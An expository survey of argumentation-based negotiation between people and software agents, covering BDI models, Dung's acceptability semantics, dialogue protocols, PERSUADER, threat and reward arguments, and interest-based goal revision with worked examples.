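# Argumentation-Based Negotiation of Goals Between People and Agents

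## What it means to negotiate a goal with an agent

In argumentation-based negotiation, parties try to reach agreement by exchanging reasons as well as offers. Computer scientists developed it from the 1990s onward, mostly so that software agents with conflicting interests could reach agreements among themselves. *Argumentation-based negotiation*, a survey of the field by Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues (2004), uses "agent" to mean a computer system that acts flexibly and on its own in some environment to meet its design objectives.

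The parties can negotiate over a goal, as well as over a price or a delivery date. Suppose an assistant program proposes that its user cycle to work, because she wants to get fitter. She objects that the road is dangerous, and after some discussion they settle on swimming twice a week. Swimming is then a revised goal, because both parties accept it and it differs from the one the program first proposed.

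### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Most formal work on such exchanges assumes an agent with beliefs, desires and intentions. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) based its case for all three on the demands of air-traffic management, where the authors' system OASIS was then being tested at Sydney airport. Beliefs are the system's information about the likely state of the world, such as the wind field and the condition of the runway, and they can be wrong. Desires are the system's objectives, which can conflict. For example, it may not be possible to land one flight at 19:00, land another at 19:01 and also get the most out of the runway. Rao and Georgeff therefore distinguish desires from goals, which should be compatible with one another. Intentions are the course of action the system has currently chosen.

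Storing intentions, the third part, saves an agent from having to recompute the best action from its beliefs and desires at every moment. That computation takes time, and the wind can change while it runs. An agent that never reconsiders has the opposite problem, because it keeps following its plan after the weather has changed. A stored intention lets the agent keep to a plan and reconsider it only when something significant happens.

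How readily an agent reconsiders its plan is a design choice. Rao and Georgeff describe a blindly committed agent, which refuses any change to its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments. A single-minded agent lets its beliefs change and drops commitments accordingly, and an open-minded agent also does this when its desires change. Argument therefore cannot make a blindly committed agent give up a commitment. A person can get a single-minded agent to drop a plan by telling it that a road is closed, but not by arguing that a different goal is more worthwhile.

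### Taking on somebody else's goal

Goal adoption means taking on a goal as one's own, and so planning and acting to achieve it. *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* describes goal adoption and goal delegation as the basis of exchange and cooperation.

*Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1998) gives a formal account of how one entity comes to adopt another's goal. For things without motivations, adoption is obligatory. A cup, for example, serves Anne's goal whenever she stores her tea in it. Autonomous agents generate their own goals from motivations such as hunger or curiosity, and for them adoption is voluntary. If Anne asks Bill to help her move a table, he can refuse.

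Let *g* be the goals that Anne puts to Bill, and *m(g)* the benefit of satisfying them, measured against his own motivations. Bill adopts *g* only if he knows of no other set of goals *h* with *m(h)* > *m(g)*. Helping Anne must therefore be at least as beneficial to him as any alternative he knows of, and being worthwhile is not enough. Luck and d'Inverno call adoption by an autonomous agent a matter of negotiation or persuasion, but they specify only the states before and after it, not how Anne gets Bill to agree.

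*Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) proposes a "double filter" against influence, which gives an agent control over both its beliefs and its goals. Promises and threats can change an agent's goals but not its beliefs. An agent adopts another's goal out of self-interest, so Anne may persuade Bill to lift a table by promising him lunch. Promising him lunch won't make him believe that the table is light. To change that belief, she has to offer relevant and credible information.

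Under a different test, from *Strength And Order In Practical Reasoning* (2002), an agent is justified in adopting a goal only while the reason that supports it remains undefeated. Settling a goal by this test requires a way to work out which reasons have survived the objections.

### Command, consent and argument

The simplest way to settle an agent's goal is to give an order. De Giacomo and Lespérance (2020) note in *Goal Formation through Interaction in the Situation Calculus* that even then, the designer can have the agent adopt the new goal as ordered, adapt its earlier goal to the order, or refuse.

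A second way is for one side to propose and the other to accept or reject. This gives the person a valuable veto, but a bare "no" carries very little information. Rahwan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a labour dispute. A union's agent turns down an offer that includes a modified pension plan, and management's agent comes back with a different pension plan. But the union wanted shorter hours and had no problem with the pension. If its agent had been able to explain the refusal, management could have addressed the workload immediately.

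Negotiation with reasons adds that explanation. The party that refuses can criticise the proposal, and the party that proposes can justify it. Rahwan and colleagues see a further advantage: older methods of automated negotiation take each side's preferences as fixed, and often as a true guide to its benefit. A car buyer may favour one brand because she believes it makes safer cars. If the belief is false, her preference works against her, and a good argument can correct it. (A bad argument can also install such a belief in the first place, through exactly the same channel.)

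Negotiation can also end in a goal that neither side proposed. In De Giacomo and Lespérance's example, Fred wants to watch a film or play cards, Barney wants to watch a film or have tea in the garden, and they end up going out. To describe such results, the two researchers borrow a model from family therapy that sorts the options into four regions: those both parties want, those only Fred wants, those only Barney wants, and those neither has mentioned as a wish. After the conversation Fred either keeps or discards each region, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible "relational styles". Fred ends up with the film and the tea if he replaces his wishes with Barney's, and with only the film if he keeps just what they share. Going out comes from the fourth region, so they could not have reached it by accepting or rejecting what was on either man's list. The sixteen styles are useful for describing where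 a conversation can end, but they don't account for reasons. Fred's style determines what he ends up wanting, however good or bad Barney's case for tea may be.

### Which arguments stand

An argument here is a claim together with the reasons for it. One argument attacks another when it gives a reason to reject it, by denying a premise, the conclusion or the step between them. In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, Dung (1995) showed how to work out which arguments are acceptable from the attacks alone, regardless of what the arguments are about. His framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which attacks which.

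An argument X is acceptable with respect to a set S if S defends X, meaning that for every argument that attacks X, some member of S attacks that attacker. To build the grounded extension, we start with the empty set and collect every argument acceptable with respect to it, which gives the arguments that nothing attacks. We then collect every argument acceptable with respect to that new set, and repeat until the set stops growing. The grounded extension is the most cautious of Dung's several definitions of which arguments a reasoner should accept.

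A chain of three arguments shows the rule at work. The paper *Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues* follows three colleagues, Harry, George and Jane, who are choosing a restaurant, and one stretch of their talk has the right shape:

- A: Harry argues for the Thai Palace because it is cheaper than La Zingara.
- B: George objects that they would need a cab, at about ten dollars each.
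- C: Harry answers that even with the cab it is as cheap as La Zingara.

C attacks B, and B attacks A. Writing F(S) for everything acceptable with respect to S:

F(∅) = {C}
F({C}) = {A, C}
F({A, C}) = {A, C}

C is accepted first because nothing attacks it. C defends A against B, so A is accepted too. B is not accepted because nothing can defend it against C. George says he is persuaded.

Strictly speaking, Harry has weakened his claim from "cheaper" to "as cheap", since a $15 meal and a $10 cab ride add up to $25, the same as La Zingara. Dung's framework cannot represent this change because it leaves out the contents of arguments. Arguments about goals require a more detailed account that shows which belief, higher goal or lower goal an objection attacks.

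When two arguments attack each other and nothing else intervenes, the grounded extension, which is the set of arguments a cautious reasoner accepts, is empty. In Dung's example, one argument concludes that Richard Nixon is a pacifist because he is a Quaker, and the other that he is not a pacifist because he is a Republican. The same deadlock arises when a person and an agent have equally good but opposing reasons. Dung takes as his principle the old saying that "the one who has the last word laughs best", so either side can break the tie by finding one more argument that the other cannot answer.

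### The parts of a dialogue game

Dung's rule applies to a set of arguments already laid out. In a conversation the parties lay them out one at a time, and researchers model this as a game with rules. Xydis, Castagna and colleagues list the usual parts of such a game in *Applications of Argumentation-based dialogues*. A move has a sender, a content and a locution, which is the type of utterance, such as propose, assert, challenge, accept, reject or retract. The protocol sets which locutions each party may use at each point and when the dialogue ends. For example, a protocol might require a party to answer a question with a reason and nothing else.

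A strategy is a participant's method for choosing among the moves that the protocol allows. Formally, it is a function that maps the dialogue so far and the participant's private knowledge to a set of moves. The distinction between protocol and strategy matters for protecting the weaker party, because both sides can see the protocol and hold each other to it, but a strategy draws on knowledge that the other side cannot see.

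A commitment store is the public record of what a participant has asserted or accepted and has not withdrawn. *A Framework for Deliberation Dialogues* (Hitchcock, McBurney and Parsons, 2001) traces the device to the philosopher Charles Hamblin's work of 1970. Under a typical rule, a participant must retract an assertion before asserting its opposite.

Commitment is different from belief. Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, explains this with the trick question "Have you stopped cheating on your income tax returns?" The question is unfair to most people but fair to someone who has just admitted to cheating, because its fairness depends on what the person has conceded, whatever either party privately thinks. Walton adds that people also have half-hidden commitments, which others infer from their words and conduct. A man who has often lectured his wife on putting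 family first can expect criticism if he stays in a business meeting while their daughter is ill. An agent that keeps long records of what its user has said would have plenty of material for inferring such commitments.

### Persuasion, negotiation and deliberation

The rules that suit a dialogue depend on its purpose. In 1995 the philosophers Walton and Erik Krabbe published a classification of dialogues that most later formal work has followed. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, in *Computational Representation of Persuasive Argument*, summarise its six types roughly as follows.

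| Type | Starting situation | Aim of the dialogue | Aim of each participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflicting points of view | Resolve the conflict by words | Persuade the other |
| Negotiation | Conflicting interests and a need to cooperate | Make a deal | Get the best for oneself |
| Deliberation | A need for action | Reach a decision | Influence the outcome |
| Inquiry | Nobody knows the answer | Agreed new knowledge | Find or destroy a proof |
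| Information-seeking | One party lacks knowledge | Spread knowledge | Gain, pass on or hide it |
| Eristic (quarrel) | Antagonism | An accommodation in the relationship | Strike the other party |

The first three bear directly on goals. Atkinson and colleagues show how they arise from what each side wants at the start. If one party wants an action done and the other wants it left undone, the result is persuasion or plain disagreement. If neither has a view, they deliberate. These disputes may not have a single right answer, because people can choose their goals in a way they cannot choose their beliefs, and two rational people with the same facts may choose differently.

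*Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues* distinguishes the two by whose preferences determine the best option. In persuasion, it is the option that is best for the party being persuaded, who may ignore the persuader's wishes, while in deliberation it is the one that is best for the group. In the paper's example, three colleagues choose a restaurant in two versions of a conversation, with the same underlying views and many of the same arguments in both. They go to the Thai Palace when Harry sets out to persuade the others, but when all three deliberate they choose La Zingara, which is closer and has atmosphere and wine.

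Hitchcock and colleagues draw the other boundary, between deliberation and negotiation. Revealing what one knows and prefers can hurt in a negotiation, but it helps everyone in a deliberation, since the best option may depend on facts that no single participant has. They define any discussion in which the parties are unwilling to share as a negotiation, whatever the parties call it. The type of dialogue also determines which tactics are fair. Walton observes that a threat is out of place in a critical discussion but can be legitimate in a negotiation.

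Real conversations can mix these types of dialogue. Walton calls the types normative models, which need not match any actual exchange exactly, and Hitchcock and colleagues note that people negotiating a purchase may also seek information, persuade and deliberate along the way. In the talk about cycling to work, the user and the agent could easily try to persuade each other about whether the road is dangerous, deliberate about what else would make her fitter if neither has a fixed answer, and negotiate a deal in which she swims on Tuesdays provided that the agent stops its morning reminders. Nobody announces these changes. The locutions can be identical in persuasion and deliberation, and the participants may even disagree about which one they are in. So a person may think that she and the agent are working out together what to do, when the agent's strategy has had a fixed target from the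 start.

### Two questions about people

Most of these definitions assume that both parties are software. Hitchcock and colleagues offer their model for dialogues "between autonomous agents", and the survey by Rahwan and colleagues has the same scope. For dialogues between a person and a program, Xydis and colleagues distinguish one-way from two-way systems. In a one-way system, the user can ask how the program reached its conclusion but cannot change anything in its store of knowledge. In a two-way system, what the user says enters that store and affects the arguments that the program can build. A person can negotiate a goal only in a two-way system, because her objections must be able to affect the program's arguments.

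Another problem is that the agent may argue too well. Prakken's *Models of Persuasion Dialogue* holds that a good dialogue system resolves conflicts fairly and effectively. Those two aims may be compatible when the parties are well matched, but an agent can search everything it has stored for a reply, while a person has only what comes to mind in the moment. Under Dung's rule, an objection she thinks of after the dialogue ends doesn't count. The grounded extension is the same whether the agent's argument stands because it is right or because she ran out of answers.

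## How a goal is defended and attacked in formal models

Dung's method sorts existing arguments. Katia Sycara's program PERSUADER, described ten years earlier in *Persuasive Argumentation in Resolution of Collective Bargaining Impasses* (Sycara-Cyranski, 1985), produces its own. It acts as a mediator when a company and a union cannot agree on a contract, and its arguments aim to change what the two sides want.

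### PERSUADER and its goal trees

PERSUADER represents each party as a tree of goals. A company's highest goal is more profit. Its subgoals include higher sales and lower production costs, and goals further down the tree include cheaper labour and a better public image. The tree also records how much each goal matters to the party. For a company it has never dealt with, the program starts from a typical tree or one from a similar company. Later researchers call such an estimate of what the other side believes and cares about an opponent model.

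An argument in PERSUADER connects a proposal to a goal in the tree. In Sycara-Cyranski's example, a textile company refuses to let seniority decide promotions and layoffs. The mediator answers that seniority improves morale, so the plant will run more efficiently and costs will fall. The company objects that several key employees are junior and would be laid off first. The mediator's model didn't include this concern, so the mediator adds it and looks for a past case with the same problem. In that case, the union let the company exempt key employees in exchange for extra seniority for union officers and stewards. The company accepts the same compromise.

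A mediator can also try to change how much an issue matters to a party. If a union is holding out for higher wages, the mediator may warn that they will make the company uncompetitive and lead to layoffs, which works if the union cares more about jobs than pay. Or the mediator can change the party's idea of a good figure. When a union rejects an extra 10 cents an hour in health benefits as too low, the mediator can point to contracts in which similar unions settled for that much or less.

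Sycara-Cyranski ranked six kinds of argument by their usual persuasive power. From weakest to strongest, they are appeals to a universal principle (such as a decent standard of living), "minor standards" (special circumstances, such as hazardous work, that justify departing from the industry norm), prevailing practice, counterexamples from the party's own past, appeals to self-interest, and threats. A mediator can use a threat by convincing a company that its employees will strike. The ranking is only a default, because an appeal to principle is more persuasive to a company that worries about its public image.

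Sycara (1988), in *Resolving Goal Conflicts via Negotiation*, describes PERSUADER's proposals as "goal relaxations", or loosened versions of the goals in conflict. *Dispute Mediation* (Sycara, 1990) explains that if a party rejects a compromise, the program can either improve it or argue until the party sees it differently. Only the improved compromise gives the party more of what it asked for. PERSUADER demonstrates how a program can construct arguments about goals, but its negotiations were hypothetical, so they don't show whether a real union would find those arguments convincing.

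### Threats, promises and appeals between agents

Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik (1998), in *Reaching agreements through argumentation*, removed the mediator and had agents argue directly with each other. Their agents distinguish between an "intention-to", which the agent can carry out itself, and an "intention-that", for which it needs another agent. Agents use arguments to get help with the second kind. For example, a robot digging in poor light on Mars may intend that the ground around it be scanned, but only another robot has the camera. The first robot therefore has to persuade the other robot to intend to do the scan.

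The agent begins with a plain request. If the other agent refuses, the first agent generates whatever arguments the situation allows and sends the mildest. If that fails, it sends a stronger one. The table lists the six types of argument in the order the program tries them.

| Argument | Condition for using it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevailing practice | A third agent with the same goals has already done the action | Other robots came through higher temperatures unharmed |
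| Counterexample | The hearer has done something similar despite the goal it now cites | A teenager says that studying until midnight is unhealthy, but stayed at a party until 2 a.m. |
| Past promise | The hearer has a memory, and once promised this action in return for something | A child promised to clean the house if her parents bought her something |
| Self-interest | The hearer may have missed a consequence, and the action belongs to a plan for something it desires | An employee tells her company that it will benefit if it pays for her Japanese lessons |
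| Future reward | The hearer has a memory, and the speaker can do something useful that the hearer cannot | A robot with skilled fingers offers to sort another's mineral samples |
| Threat | The speaker can do something that would defeat a desire of the hearer's | The same robot threatens to smash the other's camera lens |

Kraus and colleagues put threats last, even though they consider them the most effective in the short run. Carrying out a threat can take a lot of resources, and an agent that doesn't carry out its threats loses credibility. Rewards come before threats because they encourage cooperation later on. Appeals to practice or to past conduct are weak but take almost no resources.

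The agent that receives a request first checks whether it is able to do what the other wants. It agrees at once if the action conflicts with none of its current goals and the argument is convincing, and refuses at once if the action does conflict and the argument is unconvincing. In the remaining cases, and always for threats and rewards, it computes an acceptance value. Let *d* be the number of steps in its plan if it does what the other asks, and *n* the number if it refuses. Let *d′* and *n′* be the steps among these that depend on somebody else, and *p* and *q* the total worth of the goals it will reach if it complies or refuses. Then the basic value is

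V = [(n + 1)/(d + 1) + 2(n′ + 1)/(d′ + 1)] × (p + 1)/(q + 1)

If complying changes nothing, V is 3. The agent agrees when V exceeds a threshold that its designer has chosen. (Kraus and colleagues arrived at the exact formula by trial and error.)

An invented example shows how a threat changes this calculation. Suppose that if the robot with the camera refuses to help, its plan has 4 steps, 1 of which depends on others, and reaches goals worth 40. If it helps, its plan has 5 steps and reaches goals worth 30. V is then (5/6 + 2) × 31/41, or about 2.1, so with a threshold of 3 it should refuse. Now the other robot threatens to smash its lens, which would lengthen the plan for refusing to 6 steps, make 2 of them depend on others and cut the worth of its goals to 15. The threatening robot has carried out half of its past threats, so the robot with the camera counts half of the damage. That makes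 *n* equal to 5, *n′* 1.5 and *q* 27.5, and V rises to (6/6 + 2.5) × 31/28.5, or about 3.8. The robot gives in because the threat has made refusing worse, although helping is worth the same to it as before.

A labour dispute in the same paper illustrates the effect on goals. Management threatens layoffs unless the union withdraws its wage claim. The union prefers jobs to higher pay and believes the threat, so it drops the goal of a wage increase. In Rao and Georgeff's terms, the threat has changed the union's goals and intentions, but the union may well still desire the increase.

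Kraus and colleagues ran their agents in a simulated world of four blocks. Each agent could move only two of the blocks, and the agents disagreed about where one block should go. After two refusals, the second agent promised a reward in the next round, when it would give up an arrangement worth 20 to it for one worth 16 that suited the first agent. In return, the disputed block would go where the second agent wanted it, which was worth 5 to that agent and left it with a net gain of 1. The first agent accepted because it needed the help. The promise therefore led both agents to change their goals.

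The researchers chose these six types of argument because people commonly find them persuasive, and they wanted their agents to be able to negotiate with humans. The program they implemented, however, negotiated with copies of itself.

### Why a goal is not a kind of belief

An agent can make threats and promises without knowing why the other side has its goal. *Towards Interest-Based Negotiation* (Rahwan, Sonenberg and Dignum, 2003) describes a dialogue in which the parties reveal and discuss the goals behind their demands. In one of the paper's examples, two children are fighting over a banana. One wants to eat it, and the other wants the peel so that the teacher will slip on it. Once they give their reasons, they can both have what they want, whereas one of them must lose if they only argue about who gets the banana.

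Most earlier models had treated arguments about goals as arguments about beliefs. Rahwan and colleagues list several reasons why this doesn't work. Unlike a belief, a goal can't be false, only unachievable, useless or unsupported. A buyer who believes that a clearly red car is green is mistaken, but a buyer who wants a green car can reject every argument against wanting one, because colour is a matter of taste.

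Someone who attacks a goal usually has another goal to offer in its place, whereas someone who attacks a belief wants the other person to give it up. Suppose a customer wants to fly with Emirates because it is cheap and quick. A travel agent who would prefer him to fly with Qantas can point out that Emirates makes it hard to change a booking, mention a cheap upgrade on Qantas, or correct him by saying that Emirates is expensive once he adds insurance.

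The reasons for a goal also include both the subgoals it depends on and the supergoal it serves. A belief rests on premises, but nobody forms one just for the sake of having another. The goal of buying a ticket to Sydney, for example, depends on subgoals such as having the money, and serves the supergoal of being in Sydney. A critic can therefore attack it from below by showing that there is no money, or from above by showing that there is no longer any point in going.

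Finally, the same reasons can support two incompatible goals. The customer may want to fly with Emirates because it is cheap and has good service, and with Qantas for the same reasons. This gives him two options, whereas contradictory beliefs drawn from the same premises would mean something was wrong with his reasoning.

### Four supports and eight attacks

A goal argument consists of a goal and its support. Rahwan and colleagues write it in this form:

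(supergoals, role, beliefs, subgoals) ⇝ goal

The wavy arrow replaces the usual sign for logical proof, because a goal doesn't follow from its support the way a conclusion follows from premises. Three relations connect the goal to its support:

- *justify(B, g)*: the beliefs B justify goal g. This is stronger than a condition, which can only end a goal by failing. A justifying belief also helps to bring the goal about, so telling an agent about a conference can give it the goal of going.
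- *achieve(S, g)*: the subgoals in S are together enough to achieve g.
- *instr(g, h)*: g is part of some plan that leads to the supergoal h. It need not be enough for h. Going to Sydney helps an academic to present a paper, but he must also prepare slides and pay the fee.

The remaining support is the agent's role. Travel agents have the goal of selling flights because that is their job. A parent can justify telling a child to be quiet simply by being the parent, which wouldn't work on a partner. Rahwan and colleagues name this support and then leave it out of their analysis, since it would require formal definitions of power and rights. Their example is therefore shorter:

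({presentPaper}, {conferenceInSydney}, {buyTicket, arrangeRoom}) ⇝ goToSydney

The paper gives eight ways to attack this argument.

| Target | The critic's claim | In the example | Effect if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | A justifying belief is false | The organisers have cancelled the conference | The goal goes, unless something else justifies it |
| Beliefs | The belief doesn't justify the goal | A conference is not reason enough to travel | The goal goes, unless something else justifies it |
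| Beliefs | The belief also justifies a conflicting goal | It is just as good a reason to help students with their talks | The agent must choose the more important goal |
| Subgoals | A subgoal is out of reach | There is no money for a ticket | The agent finds another plan or drops the goal |
| Subgoals | The subgoals are not enough | A ticket and a room won't get him there | The agent finds another plan or drops the goal |
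| Subgoals | Part of the plan defeats another goal | After paying for the ticket he can't afford the proceedings | The agent chooses between the goals or finds a plan without the clash |
| Supergoals | The goal doesn't serve the supergoal | Going to Sydney won't help him present the paper | The agent shows a plan in which it does, or the goal loses support and may go |
| Supergoals | Another plan serves the supergoal | He could present the paper in Perth | The agent compares the plans and may drop the goal |

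The objections about the students, the proceedings and Perth add a rival goal, a side effect or an alternative for the academic to weigh, without denying anything he has claimed. Such objections are the most useful for revising a goal. If he learns about Perth, he can replace his goal and still present his paper, whereas learning that the conference has been cancelled only removes a goal.

A critic can also move up the tree by asking what justifies the supergoal, then what justifies the goal above that, until they reach something the agent wants for its own sake. An attack on a belief becomes an ordinary argument about facts.

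### A drone proposes an inspection

The same method applies to a goal that a machine proposes to a person. Suppose a survey drone has 40 minutes of battery left and a mapping task that needs 30. It detects heat in a building and proposes a 15-minute inspection to its operator. Its full goal argument, including the role, might be:

({keepPeopleSafe}, surveyDrone, {heatInBuilding}, {flyToBuilding, scanInside, use15Minutes}) ⇝ inspectBuilding

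**Beliefs.** The operator replies that the building is a bakery whose ovens run all night. She accepts the heat reading but denies that it justifies an inspection, which is written ¬*justify*({heatInBuilding}, inspectBuilding). If nothing else justifies the inspection, the drone drops the goal.

**Subgoals.** The operator points out that the two tasks together take 45 minutes. A 15-minute inspection would leave the drone 25 minutes for a task that takes 30, so part of its plan would prevent it from achieving a goal it already has. The drone must decide which goal matters more or find a way to inspect the building in 10 minutes or less.

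The drone's inspection serves a supergoal, keeping people safe. A caretaker is on site and could look inside, so calling the caretaker would also achieve this supergoal, written *achieve*({callCaretaker}, keepPeopleSafe). If the drone judges that a call would keep people as safe as an inspection would, without using battery, it can give up the inspection and keep the supergoal.

The operator says that fire safety is the security staff's job and that the company sent the drone to make a map. A real operator may think of this objection about the drone's role first, but the 2003 model has no attack that corresponds to it.

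Her choice of objection affects where the two could end up. The caretaker leads towards a phone call and the battery towards a shorter inspection, while the bakery leaves nothing to inspect. (Whether they actually arrive at one of these goals also depends on the rules of their dialogue.)

### Who decides between goals

The battery objection leaves the drone with two goals and enough power for only one. The model of Rahwan and colleagues then uses a "goal selection mechanism", which takes everything the agent knows and returns the goals with the strongest support. They assume that the mechanism weighs the costs of plans against the worth of goals, and suggest one way to build it, but treat it as a black box.

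The definition also seems to contain a mistake. It requires the support for every adopted goal to be at least as strong as the support for any goal left out, but an earlier definition allows only adopted goals to have support, so taken literally there is never anything to compare. The intention is clear enough, and the mistake would be easy to fix. Even then, we could use the model to work out what an objection puts in doubt, but not whether the goal survives.

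*A Unified and General Framework for Argumentation-based Negotiation* (Amgoud, Dimopoulos and Moraitis, 2007) fills in some of this gap for offers. Each agent has arguments for the offers and ranks all arguments by strength. One argument defeats another if it conflicts with the other and the other doesn't rank at least as high. Dung's definitions then determine which arguments the agent accepts. An offer is acceptable if the agent accepts at least one argument for it, and rejected if the agent rejects every argument for it. Acceptable offers rank highest, followed by offers whose arguments are all undecided, then offers with no arguments, and finally rejected offers.

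An agent adds each new argument it hears to those it already has, which may change the status of any offer. But the ranking of arguments stays fixed during the dialogue, and Amgoud and colleagues assume that the agent can compare any two arguments it might hear. The choice between mapping and inspecting would therefore still depend on a ranking that somebody must supply, and the drone's operator probably doesn't have a complete one.

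Their framework also rules out wishful thinking, because an argument for an offer can never attack an argument for a belief. The drone's goals can't count as evidence that the battery will last 45 minutes, however much they favour an inspection.

Some disputes can't be settled by weighing. No one can check whether a conference justifies a trip, for example, and Rahwan and colleagues let social authority decide. A head of department can refuse to accept the conference as a sufficient reason, or require the academic to get a paper accepted first. If one party challenges such a link between a reason and a goal, the model allows only an appeal to authority in reply.

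An operator who has that authority can reject the drone's view that heat justifies an inspection without having to out-argue the drone. She loses this defence, the only one that doesn't depend on being good at arguing, if the drone has the authority or the designer never decided who has it. The 2003 paper leaves this to the "agent society", which it doesn't describe further.

### The car seller's two strategies

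The main example in Rahwan and colleagues is a car sale. A buyer wants a station wagon for $10,000, and the seller refuses the price. She asks what he wants the wagon for, and he says he needs a big car. She answers that modern sedans are big too, so he asks for one at $10,000 and she agrees. His supergoal of having a big car is unchanged, but his goal is now a sedan instead of a station wagon. If she had not asked about his purpose, they would probably not have reached a deal.

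In the paper's next strategy, the seller attacks the supergoal itself. She asks why the buyer needs a big car, and he says that he has a big family. She can't easily dispute this, so she says that he seems young, which is a reason not to have a big car, perhaps because small cars are cooler. If he finds this reason stronger than the one about his family, he has less reason to want a wagon.

Both strategies use permitted moves and begin with the buyer revealing something about himself. He told the seller that he wanted a big car, which let her find one he could afford, but he also told her about his family and so revealed which reason she had to outweigh. The model cannot distinguish the helpful use of such information from the harmful one.

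In Rahwan and colleagues' airline example, the travel agent argues for Qantas because of a motive such as a higher commission. They acknowledge that people may do better to hide their reasons, as bidders often do in auctions. They argue for openness when the parties know too little about the options, or about each other, to do well alone.

### Better deals, and worse ones

The claim that openness leads to better deals had long rested on intuition and examples. To make it precise, Rahwan, Sonenberg and McBurney's *Bargaining and Argument-based Negotiation* compared arguing with bargaining, in which the parties exchange offers but give no reasons. A contract is acceptable to a party if it leaves that party at least as well off as it could be alone. Bargaining can end only in a contract that both parties *believe* is acceptable. If a false belief makes one party think the best contract for both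 is unacceptable, no sequence of offers will reach that contract.

Argument can change which deals an agent finds acceptable. The paper cites the example of two home-improvement agents, one hanging a mirror and the other a painting, who each have only some of the materials they need. A deal is possible, but one of them knows only one way to do his job, so he sees no use for what the other could give him. Once he learns of another method, the same offer becomes acceptable.

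This is a bigger gain than the one in the banana story. The children could have reached their deal by offers alone if either had suggested splitting the fruit from the peel, so giving reasons mainly helped them find it. The agent in the workshop would have turned down the right offer even if somebody had made it.

Rahwan, Pasquier and colleagues (2007), in *On the benefits of exploiting underlying goals in argument-based negotiation*, extended this kind of comparison to interest-based negotiation. They provided a formal framework for comparing the deals agents can reach when they reveal their underlying goals with those they can reach through alternating offers, and used it to analyse one protocol. Such a result concerns which deals are possible and doesn't imply that two parties will find the best of them or share the gain fairly.

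The comparison with bargaining also covers cases where the beliefs are wrong. In one example, a buyer values safety at 18 and cheap spare parts at 12. He believes that a Volvo is safe and that a Toyota has cheap parts, and each costs 10. He knows nothing about Hondas. The seller tells him that the Toyota is just as safe as the Volvo, and that a Honda is safe, has cheap parts and costs only 8. But she would rather get rid of her old Toyotas, so she also tells him about a new tax cut, worth 3, for cars built in the country, which applies to the Toyota but not the Honda. His estimates change as follows.

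| | Volvo | Toyota | Honda |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 18 − 10 = 8 | 12 − 10 = 2 | unknown |
| After hearing about safety and parts | 8 | 18 + 12 − 10 = 20 | 18 + 12 − 8 = 22 |
| After hearing about the tax cut | 8 | 20 + 3 = 23 | 22 |

Without any argument, the buyer would have chosen the Volvo, which he valued at 8. Everything the seller tells him in the paper is true, so he ends up with the best car for him even though she is pursuing her own interests. If she had made up the tax cut, the same reasoning would have led him to choose the Toyota, which would really be worth 20 to him, over the Honda, which would be worth 22.

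Rahwan and colleagues prove in general that argument can leave agents better or worse off than bargaining. Suppose that two agents both prefer one contract although another is better for both. Bargaining gives them the worse contract, but argument can correct their beliefs and give them the better one. The same proof shows that agents who start with the correct preference can be argued into the wrong one and end up worse off. The theorems do not show how often either outcome occurs. According to the paper, whether argument does harm depends on how well the agents argue and reason, how much time they have, and whether they try to deceive each other.

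All these comparisons assume that each party knows exactly what its own desires are worth to it. Argument can change the buyer's beliefs about cars, but safety is worth 18 to him throughout, and this fixed value lets us say whether he gained or lost. The researchers planned to drop this assumption, and they describe a seller who first persuades a customer to care about safety and then convinces him that the car he prefers isn't safe. His original desires may favour one car and his new ones another, and the model has no rule for deciding which set to use in judging whether he got a good deal.

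## Dialogue rules that lead from a proposed goal to a revised one

An objection can show that a proposed goal is poor, but someone still has to suggest a better one, and the dialogue rules determine whether anyone can. Some protocols only let the parties select a goal that at least one of them already had in mind, while others let them create a goal in response to objections. For example, many sets of rules let a drone's operator object that its proposed 15-minute inspection needs more charge than the battery has, but fewer let the two of them use her objection to develop a shorter inspection that neither had planned.

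Researchers wrote most of these protocols for software agents. A few groups, however, had a human user in mind from the start.

### Correcting a plan with a user

Chu-Carroll and Carberry (1995), in *Response Generation in Collaborative Negotiation*, describe a system that advises people on plans they will carry out. They analysed transcripts of real consultations, in which disagreements could continue well past the first exchange of conflicting beliefs, so they modelled the conversation as a repeating cycle. One party proposes actions and beliefs for the shared plan, and the other evaluates them and proposes modifications to anything it doesn't accept. Since a modification is also a proposal, the first party evaluates it and may modify it again.

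In their example, the system believes that Dr. Smith is teaching AI next semester. The user replies that he isn't, because he is going on sabbatical next year. The system first evaluates the user's reason. It accepts that professors on sabbatical don't teach, but it has two pieces of evidence against the sabbatical: Dr. Smith has postponed it until 1997, and he won't be visiting IBM next year, perhaps the only place he would want to spend it. The system grades each belief as warranted, strong or weak, and treats evidence as only as strong as its weakest part. The evidence clearly favours the system's view, so it rejects the claim that he is going on sabbatical, and then the claim that he isn't teaching AI. If the evidence had been more evenly balanced, the system and the user would have shared information before the system decided.

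Next, the system predicts whether refuting the user's reason would be enough to change the user's mind, and disputes the conclusion directly only if it would not. For evidence, it prefers facts it is most confident of, facts that are new to the user, and short chains of reasoning. It therefore mentions the postponed sabbatical but not IBM. If the system and the user had agreed about Dr. Smith's teaching, the system would have ignored any disagreement about the reasons.

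The system can modify the user's proposal only when both of them believe the proposal is unacceptable, so it has to convince the user or give way. This rule stops the system from overruling the user, but a dishonest system could still use its predictions about what will change her mind to mislead her. Chu-Carroll and Carberry exclude this by assuming that collaborating agents are honest and don't strategically withhold information.

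The user's goal stays fixed throughout, and only the beliefs and the plan are open to negotiation. James Allen, Nate Blaylock and George Ferguson at the University of Rochester made the goals part of the conversation too. In *Managing Communicative Intentions in Dialogue Using a Collaborative Problem-Solving Model* (2002), Blaylock objected that most earlier work on recognising a speaker's intentions covered only "master-slave" collaboration and could not account for conversations in which either partner may take the initiative.

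In the Rochester model, partners solving a problem together can adopt, defer or abandon objectives as they talk. Blaylock, Allen and Ferguson (2003), in *Managing Communicative Intentions with Collaborative Problem Solving*, treat the intention behind an utterance as an attempt to change the state of this joint problem solving. When the drone suggests an inspection, it is trying to get the pair to adopt an objective. The operator might answer that the inspection can wait until the map is finished, which defers the objective without rejecting it.

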